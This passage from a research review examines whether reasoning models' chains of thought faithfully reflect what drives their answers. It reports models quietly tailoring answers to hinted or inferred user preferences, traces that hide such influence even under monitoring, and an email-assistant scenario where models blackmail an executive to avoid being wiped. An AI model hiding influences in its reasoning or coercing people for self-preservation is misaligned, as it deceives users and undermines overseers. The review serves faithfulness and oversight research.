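Real prompts may contain signs of what the user would like to hear, though most don't contain a professor's opinion about the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and included evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

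Their main measure is the share of answers that match the user's preference although the trace states no decision to tailor them:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of matching answers whose trace states the decision)

If half of the answers match, and the trace states the decision in 40% of those, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

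However, a matching answer may not depend on the evidence. Each scenario appeared with evidence for both sides, so a model that ignored it and always took the same side would match half the time. Averaged over the models, the share of matching answers was between 0.43 and 0.58 in every condition. When an answer matches by chance, there is no tailoring for the trace to mention, so part of the gap could arise because models used the tool results less.

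Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a run only if the same model took no firm position without the evidence. Their results therefore show little about whether a hidden preference can override a confident answer.

### How the classifier changes the rate

The measured rate also depends on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced traces. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. The figure rose to 82.6% when three language models also judged the traces that the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

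The table compares the second and third methods by type of hint.

| Hint | Influenced traces | Keywords, then panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

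For the professor hint, 883 traces were classified as faithful by the panel method but not by Sonnet, and only two were classified the opposite way. A typical trace mentions the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a claim that careful analysis also leads to B. The keyword search counts the mention, but Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer, not the professor's suggestion. Neither method can determine whether the analysis produced the answer.

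The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet. The 74.4% figure for the keyword search alone is less certain, because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%.

Other studies have similar problems. Gema and colleagues' second judge, from a different company, found more stated decisions than the first for every model. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time. But it found only 31% of the traces that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. Agreement can be high despite these errors when few traces acknowledge the hint.

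### Flips that might have happened anyway

An answer can also change between two runs for reasons other than the hint. The hint experiment in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* shows how often this could matter.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the test problems from two maths datasets, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked it again and added "I think the answer is", followed by the correct answer and "but I'm not sure". They kept the new trace if the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. This gave 185 traces for Llama and 70 for Qwen, with only three rejected for mentioning the hint.

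They then sampled fresh answers to the same problems without the hint. Llama solved 59% of its flipped problems in one fresh sample. With two fresh samples, only 47 of Llama's 185 problems (25%) and 20 of Qwen's 70 (29%) were wrong both times. If Llama had the same 59% chance of solving every problem, it would have failed about 17% of them twice. The set therefore probably includes some problems that Llama usually solves and some that it rarely solves.

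If a model solves a problem 59% of the time, 24% of pairs of runs will have a wrong answer followed by a right one, even if the hint has no effect. Some of the 185 traces may therefore be ordinary successful attempts in which the written working produced the answer. The researchers recognise this and claim only that the sampled answer changed in the hinted condition and that the trace didn't mention the hint, not that the model was unable to solve the problem.

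This is less of a concern when hints point to wrong answers, as in *Lie to Me*. Suppose any small change to the prompt would alter 15% of a model's answers. With four options, about a third of those changes would be to the hinted answer, so about 5% of runs would by chance count as influenced. That is well below the 20% to 45% that Young observed. In *Two Regimes*, the hint pointed to the correct answer, which is also the answer a second attempt is most likely to give.

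The text of the traces was of limited use for finding the flips. A classifier trained on it separated hinted flips from solutions written without a hint with an AUROC of 0.611 for Llama and 0.751 for Qwen. Some of this separation probably reflects differences in problem difficulty, because the flips came from problems the model had first failed and the other solutions came from problems it had solved.

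### Twenty samples with and without a hint

The invented example below shows what repeated sampling could add. Four models answer "What is 17 × 24?" twenty times on its own and twenty times with the line "I think it's 398" added to the prompt. None of the traces mentions the line.

| Model | Answers without the hint | Entropy | Answers with the hint | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, swayed | 408 ×12, 398 ×5, 418 ×3 | 0.94 | 398 ×19, 408 ×1 | 0.20 |
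| Uncertain, unaffected | 408 ×12, 398 ×5, 418 ×3 | 0.94 | 408 ×11, 398 ×6, 418 ×3 | 0.97 |
| Certain, swayed | 408 ×20 | 0 | 398 ×20 | 0 |
| Certain, unaffected | 408 ×20 | 0 | 408 ×20 | 0 |

The first and third models give the suggested answer almost every time, so they seem confident. A user who sees only the answers given with the hint would therefore have most reason to doubt the second model, even though the hint had no effect on it. Token probabilities wouldn't help much either, because each trace would already contain an answer and so make that answer probable.

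Entropy without the hint is high for the first two models because their answers were not settled. High entropy can therefore identify questions where a hint might sway the answer, but it doesn't show whether one did. It also misses the third model, which was certain of its answer until the hint changed it.

The change in entropy is also an unreliable sign. The hint swayed both the first and third models, but entropy fell for the first and stayed at zero for the third. If the hint had swayed the third model in only ten of the twenty runs, its entropy would have risen to 0.69.

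Comparing the answers themselves is more informative. The first model's share of 398 answers rises from 25% to 95%, while the second model's rise from five to six could easily be chance. Since the first model would have answered 398 about five times anyway, the hint probably accounts for about 14 of the 19 times it did so, though the samples don't show which ones.

The usual test compares only one run without the hint to one run with it. More than a fifth of the time, such a pair from the second model would count as a flip to 398, even though the hint had no effect.

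### Evidence on entropy and suggestion

No published study seems to have sampled answers repeatedly with and without a hint, then tested whether the entropy identifies the traces that hide the hint. Zaman and Srivastava measured the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint, but to study how the hint worked, not to build a detector. A few related studies test parts of the idea.

*AMEL* (2026) supports the view that unsettled answers are easier to sway. It measured how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's yes-or-no judgements, and the entropy of ten baseline answers to each item. Baseline entropy had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the size of the shift. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because unsettled answers differ between samples even when nothing has influenced them. The average shift is better evidence, since random changes in opposite directions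 should cancel out. The average was 0.092 for items with low but non-zero entropy and 0.135 for items with high entropy.

These items would be hard to identify without sampling. The model gave the same answer all ten times (zero entropy) on 79% of the items the author had labelled ambiguous.

Older evidence is less encouraging. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) changed the wording of survey questions in ways known to bias people. Answer entropy had no clear relationship with the size of the effect in seven of nine models, and correlated weakly with it in the other two. These models are old, and changing a question's wording differs from suggesting an answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that the relationship holds for every model.

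*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) samples a model's answers at temperature 1 and calculates their entropy before applying any conversational pressure. This can distinguish a model that changes its answer because it was uncertain from one that abandons an answer it had given consistently. In the invented example, it would distinguish the first model from the third.

There is also some evidence that a biased prompt can make an unsure model look sure. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. Bias in the prompt lowered their measured epistemic entropy, the part of uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and lowered it more when the model was less confident without the bias. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since entropy that is already near zero has little room to fall.

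*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tested user suggestions followed by "I am about z% sure I am correct", with z set to 20 or 80. Any such addition changes the distribution of answers from which a detector estimates uncertainty, so two users who ask the same question with different degrees of confidence could get different entropy readings.

### Memorised answers and strong priors

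If a model has memorised an answer or strongly favours one, its samples agree from the start. Researchers can test the effect of a hint by deleting it and asking again, but a user can't remove what the model learned in training, so there is no neutral version of the question to compare the samples with. The leaning towards "yes" or "no" that Arcuschin and colleagues found in their paired questions is a preference of this kind.

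Training can also teach a model to rely on a shortcut. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could reach about 75% accuracy by copying them. With standard reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its stated reasoning rarely mentioned the hints. Four changes to the training method made it mention them substantially more often.

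When something other than the trace is enough to determine the answer, the model might give the same answer without the trace. Zaman and Srivastava tested this on traces that followed a hint without mentioning it. They left the hint in the prompt and replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and the highest share among their three small models was 60%. In most cases, though, the answer stayed the same. When the hint was a metadata tag containing the answer, two larger models almost always kept their answers, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

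This test has the same weakness as step removal. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the original trace, because the model may have used it even if it could also have reached the answer another way.

A trace can also be unnecessary and still describe something the answer depended on. Zaman and Srivastava trained a model to forget one step of its trace, then asked it for the answer with no trace. They applied this test only where the model gave the same answer with and without the trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the tested traces had a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. This suggests that a model can rely on a fact whether or not it writes the fact down, though the result is not conclusive because forgetting one fact may disturb related ones. The test requires the model's weights, so someone with grey-box access cannot run it.

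### When an unnecessary trace matters

A confident, correct answer may not need any reasoning. The name of the first person on the Moon, for example, does not have to be derived. A user who only wants the answer, and can check it, loses little if the stated reasoning did not produce it.

It matters more when someone uses the trace to judge what the model can do. All of the hinted answers in *Two Regimes* were correct, so an accuracy check would pass them all. Without the hint, Llama failed 47 of the 185 problems on all three attempts, counting the original one, but an auditor might conclude from the tidy working that it could solve all 185. Users who don't know the answer would have no hint to give the model.

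Stated reasons that did not produce the answer can also mislead people who act on them. A model might recommend rejecting a loan application in all twenty samples and always cite the applicant's income, although it would have reached the same decision from the postcode alone. Even if the decision is correct under the lender's rules, an applicant who later earns more and reapplies could get the same answer, and an auditor who checked only the income calculation would miss the role of the postcode.

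The same is true of advice that follows a preference found in a user's emails. It may be harmless if the model doesn't mention the preference when the user asked for tailored advice, but a user who wanted an independent opinion needs to know that the model adjusted its answer to suit them. Twenty identical answers would not reveal that adjustment.

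## Uncertain answers, honest guesses and unfaithful reasoning

Variation in a model's answers gives users a warning, but the warning may have nothing to do with faithfulness. The human labels on FaithCoT-Bench suggest that false alarms would be common. In the release that *Two Regimes* analysed, experts judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful. If a signal flagged exactly the wrong answers, more than half of its flags would therefore be false alarms.

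### Faithful reasoning that gives different answers

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a user asks "How many days are there from 3 March to 10 March?" twenty times. Twelve traces subtract 3 from 10 and answer 7. The other eight count both end dates and answer 8. The answer entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers.

But every trace includes the choice that decided its answer, so in the entropy identity, almost all the variation in the answer is shared with the trace. A trace that leaves out the other reading is incomplete, but the counting it describes still produced the answer. The user should take the entropy as a sign that the question needs rewording.

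Faithful reasoning also produces varied answers on hard calculations. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the answer depends on every step, the model is right in about 60% of runs. Twenty runs might give twelve correct answers and eight different wrong ones, with an entropy of 1.50. A model that ignored its working and recalled the answer from memory would give the same answer every time. So some variation on a long calculation may be a sign that the model is using the steps it writes.

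Honest guesses can also vary between runs. A model asked when a small town's iron bridge opened might write "I don't know the date. Most bridges like this date from 1870 to 1890, so I'll guess." Its answers could be 1875, 1880 and 1884 in three runs, and the trace is faithful because it identifies the year as a guess. If the model instead wrote "The town records give the opening date", its answers could vary in the same way, but the trace would be wrong about where the year came from.

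We can distinguish these two traces by reading them but not by measuring entropy. High entropy is a stronger sign of unfaithful reasoning when the traces contain no expressions of doubt, as with the film date that Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented.

### Measuring what an answer depends on

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that uncertainty and unfaithfulness occur together. They measure what share of an answer's dependence on the trace comes from steps outside the answer's stated support.

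The model writes numbered steps and a final answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then picks the smallest set of steps whose results are enough to derive the answer, called the support. The researchers calculate the probabilities of the answer's tokens after the question and the whole trace, after the question and the support, and after the question alone.

They compare these distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

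KL(p ‖ r) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / r(v)]

outside part = KL(whole trace ‖ support only)

support part = KL(support only ‖ question only)

answer unfaithfulness = outside part / (outside part + support part)

When an answer has several tokens, each part is a sum over those tokens. The table shows made-up probabilities for 17 × 24, with the line "340 + 68 = 408" as the support.

| Context | 408 | 398 | 418 |
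|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Question and support | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Question and whole trace | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The outside part is 0.072 and the support part is 0.226, so the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.24.

This example also shows a problem with the definition. The outside part comes from the lines "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", which count as outside the support because only the last line is needed to derive the answer directly. But both lines belong to the derivation, and a model that uses them to confirm the total is arguably reasoning well. Some of what Liu and colleagues call unfaithful would therefore not be unfaithful in the ordinary sense, which is that the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer.

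### The hidden-answer test

Liu and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to hidden influences by collecting an ordinary response to each question, then asking again with extra information in the prompt. In one condition, the prompt attributed the model's earlier answer to a highly qualified expert. In another, it outlined the model's earlier solution. Both prompts told the model not to reveal that it had received this information.

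They expected the hidden answer to make the final answer less faithful and the hidden outline to affect the whole trace. The table shows Qwen3-30B's average unfaithfulness as a percentage. MATH and Omni-MATH-2 contain maths problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| Dataset | Measured on | No extra information | Hidden answer | Hidden outline |
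|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.93 | 6.21 | 4.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.69 | 19.61 | 20.51 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

The pattern matches the predictions, but the changes are small. On MATH, about 95% of the answer's measured dependence is on its stated support, even with the answer in the prompt. For Ministral-3-8B on the Wikipedia questions, the hidden answer raised the score only from 13.92 to 14.99. The rise on MATH was larger when Qwen3-30B could write in any format, from 9.18 to 18.47. These averages don't show how well the score would identify individual responses that used the hidden answer.

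In a more striking example from the paper, the problem is to find the area enclosed by a curve, which turns out to be a circle of area 25π. When the prompt included the hidden answer, the model wrote much the same derivation in the same four steps, and each step had the same support, but the answer's unfaithfulness rose from almost zero to 12.5%. A reader who saw only the two traces would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

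Part of the increase may come from how the score is calculated. Putting the answer in the prompt makes it more probable before any reasoning, so the support has less to add. In the multiplication example, suppose a hint raises the question-only probability of 408 from 0.60 to 0.80, the other two answers share the rest in the same proportions as before, and nothing else changes. The support part falls from 0.226 to 0.037 and unfaithfulness rises from 0.24 to 0.66, although the outside part stays the same. The higher score does reflect that the answer now depends less on the stated step, but it doesn't show that the model relied more on anything outside the support.

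### The link with uncertainty

Liu and colleagues then compared unfaithfulness with uncertainty, which they measured as the average token entropy over the answer in a single response at temperature zero, rather than the spread of answers over repeated runs. This measure has the weakness described earlier, that a trace usually makes its own conclusion probable.

The next table gives rank correlations with this entropy. The last column gives the AUROC of answer unfaithfulness for identifying wrong answers, converted from the paper's effect sizes.

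| Model and dataset | Answer unfaithfulness | Outside part only | Whole-trace unfaithfulness | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, MATH | 0.644 | 0.801 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.883 | 0.145 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.595 | 0.856 | 0.086 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.111 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 0.733 | 0.807 | 0.173 | 0.55 |
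| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.426 | 0.842 | 0.188 | 0.53 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MATH | 0.384 | 0.596 | 0.107 | 0.58 |
| Ministral-3-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.330 | 0.631 | 0.236 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.105 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.347 | 0.483 | 0.068 | 0.49 |

Less certain answers had higher unfaithfulness in all ten combinations. Answer unfaithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently related to correctness, so the link does not simply reflect wrong answers, which was the main worry with the human labels. The results also don't seem to depend much on which model picked out the support. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek, the correlation for Qwen3-30B on MATH was 0.652.

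However, the correlation almost disappears for the trace as a whole. It also doesn't show how large the unfaithful share is. On Omni-MATH-2, where Qwen3-30B had the highest correlation, the unfaithful share in the validation test averaged about 3% without a hidden answer. An uncertain answer could have several times that share and still depend mostly on its support. The measure has no cut-off for calling a trace unfaithful, so we can't use it to work out what proportion of uncertain answers have unfaithful traces.

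### How much the definition builds in

Averaged over the traces a model might write, the outside part is a conditional mutual information. Let S be the support and R the rest of the trace. Then

I(A;R|q,S) = H(A|q,S) − H(A|q,S,R)

Entropy can't be negative, so the outside part can't exceed H(A|q,S), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the support.

The entropy in the correlations appears to correspond to the other term, H(A|q,S,R), because the model answers after the whole trace. The outside part and this entropy therefore add up to H(A|q,S). Among answers with the same total, a larger outside part would mean lower entropy, which would make the correlation negative. But the total can vary widely between answers, which pushes the correlation in the positive direction.

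Suppose the totals for three questions are 0.01, 0.10 and 1.00, and the split between the two terms can be anything from 20:80 to 80:20. The outside part and the remaining entropy are then each between 0.002 and 0.008 for the first question, 0.02 and 0.08 for the second, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the third. These ranges don't overlap, so both quantities put the questions in the same order, and their rank correlation is 1 even if the splits are random.

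The results are consistent with this explanation. In every row of the table, the outside part had a higher correlation with entropy than the unfaithful share did. The support part, which doesn't have the same limit, had correlations between −0.03 and 0.42. In the circle example, the outside part for the ordinary response was about one millionth, so totals can differ by several orders of magnitude.

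But I don't think the definition explains everything, because the limit applies to averages and a single response can exceed it. Suppose the support gives 398 a probability of 0.99 and 408 the remaining 0.01, while the whole trace reverses these numbers. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.06, but the outside part is 4.50. The answer would be confident and would contradict its support. The strong positive correlations suggest that such responses were uncommon.

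The measured values also aren't exact. Computing H(A|q,S) properly requires averaging over all the other steps the model could have written, but Liu and colleagues delete those steps from the text instead. On average, this adds an error to the outside part that depends on how badly the model predicts the answer from the shortened text. A model that predicts poorly from text with gaps would therefore seem less faithful.

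The same formula applies to intermediate steps, where the correlation weakens and often becomes negative. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it was 0.389 for the answer, 0.112 for steps that directly support the answer, and −0.476 for steps at least four links away. This is probably because much of the entropy in a long step comes from its wording, which may have little to do with earlier steps. The answer is short, so its entropy comes mostly from its content. With no prescribed format, the correlation for Qwen3-30B fell from 0.484 at the answer to 0.226 at the most distant steps, but stayed positive.

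A better test of entropy would use the hidden-answer runs, because the researchers know which prompts contained the answer. Liu and colleagues report only unfaithfulness scores for those runs. I expect an expert's endorsement to lower the answer's entropy and raise its unfaithfulness, the opposite of the correlation they found.

### Weak and strong beliefs

The link between uncertainty and unfaithfulness also depends on the kind of unfaithfulness researchers measure. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied how a model's initial leaning affects its reasoning trace and final answer. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense.

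They measured the model's belief by the probabilities it gave the answer options before writing a trace. The lower the entropy of these probabilities, the stronger they took the belief to be. The trace can't affect this entropy because the model hasn't written one yet.

The researchers measured faithfulness by asking four larger models to read each trace and choose the answer it supported, then taking the majority choice. They then removed the trace's concluding sentence and checked whether the original model chose the same answer. If a trace argued for option C and the model chose D, they counted the response as unfaithful.

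Wan and colleagues found that this kind of unfaithfulness was more likely when the model's beliefs were weak. When its beliefs were strong, the model mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, which Lanham and colleagues treated as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. A user who checked only high-entropy answers would therefore be more likely to find answers that don't match their traces, but would tend to miss traces written to justify an answer the model already favoured.

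On CommonsenseQA, the traces Mistral-7B wrote under strong beliefs were also shorter, focused more on the chosen answer and contained fewer reasons against the alternatives. These features might make a reader suspicious. The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench often recorded one-sided explanations as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The higher rate of mismatches under weak beliefs might partly reflect vague traces. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B's answer matched the one the judges inferred from its trace about 96% of the time when at least one step stated a conclusion, but about 80% of the time when none did. Traces written under weak beliefs were less likely to state a conclusion. In some mismatches, the judges and the model may therefore have drawn different conclusions from an unclear argument.

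Another of their experiments points in the opposite direction. They gave one model a trace written by another and kept only questions where the trace supported a different answer from the one the first model would have given directly. The trace also had to contain enough information for a reader to reach its answer without seeing the question. The table shows how often the model followed the trace.

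| Dataset | Trace from | Answer from | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

When the trace and the model's belief disagreed, a strong belief made the model less likely to follow the trace. On CommonsenseQA, the model did not follow the trace about half the time when its belief was strong, compared with about a fifth of the time when its belief was weak.

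This suggests why confident models can look faithful when they write their own traces. A model with a strong belief usually writes a trace that supports it, so both lead to the same answer and the check finds no mismatch, even though the answer may come mostly from the belief. The disagreement appears only when the model is given a trace it would not have written, and a model might reasonably give another model's argument less weight. Even so, the result seriously weakens the case for treating low entropy as evidence that the trace produced the answer.

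### Entropy as a model learns to skip steps

Researchers have better control over the cause of an answer when they train a small model themselves. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained three-layer models from scratch on short arithmetic chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the reasoning step. A model can get the final number from that step or directly from the question, and both methods give the same number when the step is correct.

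The researchers change the step to find out which route a model uses. If they change 18 − 19 to 50 − 19, a model that follows the step answers 31, while a model that skips it still answers 96. They call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning, which they treat as unfaithful.

The training data contained deliberate errors. In some chains, a random number replaced one of the numbers in the question or the first number in the step, but the final answer was always correct for the original question. When few steps contained errors, models learned to follow the steps. Unfaithful reasoning rose sharply once the error rate in the steps passed a threshold, which depended on how many questions also contained errors. The threshold was higher when the question was harder to solve directly, presumably because skipping the step was then harder to learn.

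One model was trained with errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps. Early in training, it reasoned step by step, and its predictions for the final number had low entropy. Entropy then rose for a while, during which predictions still had low entropy when the question and the step agreed, but the model spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they didn't. With further training, the model began to skip the step, and entropy fell again.

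Entropy was therefore high while the model was changing from faithful to unfaithful reasoning, and low once it was fully unfaithful. A detector that flagged high entropy would have flagged the model during the transition but missed it afterwards, when its answers no longer depended on its stated reasoning.

The paper calls the middle stage implicit self-verification, because the model responds differently to chains that contradict themselves. That term seems fair for detecting a conflict, but the model's uncertainty is poorly calibrated. With these error rates, the step is wrong in about nine out of ten conflicts, so the answer from the question is usually right. An even spread over 97 numbers has an entropy of 4.57, which is far more uncertainty than the data justify.

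The final stage also depends on the training data. The model stayed in the mixed stage when errors were equally common in questions and steps, and kept reasoning step by step when the steps had fewer errors. The experiments covered tiny models with a single reasoning step and no reinforcement learning, so the same sequence may not occur in large reasoning models. But they show that next-token training alone can produce a model that writes a correct step but gives a confident answer without using it.

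## Changing the question or the trace and measuring how the answer's probability moves

The arithmetic experiment could identify skip-step reasoning because the researchers changed the written step and checked whether the answer changed with it. A user who can sample a model can run a similar test by making one edit to the question or the trace and sampling again. If the answers shift, the edited part probably mattered. Measuring entropy once, without an edit, doesn't show what the answer depends on.

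### Total variation distance

Entropy is a poor measure of such a shift because it ignores which answers are likely. Suppose an edit changes a model's answers to 17 × 24 like this:

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 398 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| 418 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The favourite switches from 408 to 398, but the entropy is 0.94 both times. Total variation distance (TVD) captures the switch. For two answer distributions P and Q, it is

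TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here that is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35 + 0) = 0.35, the share of the probability that moved. TVD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

In the earlier example of four models answering with and without a hint, TVD is 0.70 and 1 for the two models that the hint swayed, and 0.05 and 0 for the other two. The model with a TVD of 1 had an entropy of zero both with and without the hint.

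TVD calculated from samples is rarely zero, even when nothing has changed. Two sets of 20 answers drawn from the "before" column will differ by about 0.16 on average, so a single reading of 0.16 is weak evidence of a change. With 100 answers in each set, the average falls to about 0.07.

### Comparing the shift with what the explanation mentions

If the answer's probability shifts after an edit, the edited part affected the answer. Testing the explanation also requires checking whether it mentions that part. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) built a measure that compares the shift in probability with whether the explanation mentions the edited part.

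An existing method, the counterfactual test, inserts a word into a question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation leaves the word out, the explanation fails. But a model can pass by repeating the whole question in every explanation. The test also only detects changes in the top answer, so it counts a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but ignores a much larger one from 1% to 49%.

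Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), uses TVD to measure how much each word mattered:

CCT = correlation between TVD and mention (1 if the explanation includes the word, 0 if not)

Suppose four inserted words have total variation distances (TVDs) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two, the correlation between a word's TVD and whether it is mentioned is 0.95. If they mention only the first and the last, it is 0.

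In one example, Llama-2-70B was told that four horses were pulling a carriage and asked whether the horses were scrawny. It gave "can't tell" a probability of 75% and "no" 24%. When the researchers changed "horses" to "joyous horses", "no" rose to 94%, for a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.70. The model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, so its explanation included the word that changed the answer.

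The next table shows the results for the same model when it wrote its explanation before answering, as in a reasoning trace.

| Task | Influential words left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 69.2% | 0.238 |

On the original test, the multiple-choice explanations look best because they leave out the fewest influential words. But their CCT is close to zero because they repeat much of the question, so they mention unimportant words almost as often as influential ones.

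The following year, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models. They found that a simpler version, which records only whether the top answer changed, predicted 92% of the variance in CCT. This somewhat weakens the first paper's case for measuring probabilities, and it means users who can't get token probabilities can use the simpler version instead. The two measures may match so closely partly because models were more confident when they explained first, which made partial shifts rarer. Users can still detect partial shifts without token probabilities by sampling the whole response many times for each version of the question.

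Correlations of this kind also depend on how often the inserted words influence the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others. In the simpler version, the correlation is 0.60 if half of the words are influential, but 0.31 if only 5% are. Random insertions rarely changed an answer, so a low score may reflect the choice of words more than the explanations. The 2025 paper therefore also proposes an AUROC-based score that doesn't have this problem.

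Larger models were more faithful on all of the paper's measures. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite on most of their tasks, but they measured whether the answer depended on the trace. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may be better at naming what influenced it and also less reliant on writing out the steps. The 2024 paper uses "explanatory faithfulness" for whether an explanation names what influenced the answer, and "causal faithfulness" for whether the answer depends on the written steps. CCT measures only explanatory faithfulness, and it does this by matching words, so an illogical explanation can score well if it includes the right words.

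### Resampling from a chosen sentence

A user can test which part of a trace affects the answer by keeping the text before a chosen sentence, letting the model write something else from there, and comparing the answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with 100 continuations per sentence. They defined a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the answer distribution with the original sentence in place and the distribution when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning.

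Models often write a deleted idea again a few lines later, which hides the idea's effect. The researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They measured the idea's importance using only the continuations where it never came back.

In the main test case, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their traces include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In four reasoning models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is roughly the difference between blackmail in 60% of runs and in 56%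 to 58%. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

A reader who took the sentence about survival as the reason for the blackmail would probably be wrong. Macar and colleagues add that self-preservation could still play a part inside the model without depending on these sentences.

They also studied traces that didn't mention a hint the model had followed. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion in the prompt and 100 times without it. They chose 40 questions where the suggestion raised the share of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that followed the suggestion without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the suggestion and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and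 so on.

The share of continuations that ended in the suggested answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On this view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and the trace is real but skewed reasoning. Consistent with this view, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

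The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because any trace that argues for option B will tend to make B more likely as it goes on, whether or not a hint started it. A fairer comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Still, the result matters because an unfaithful trace may have no single false sentence to find.

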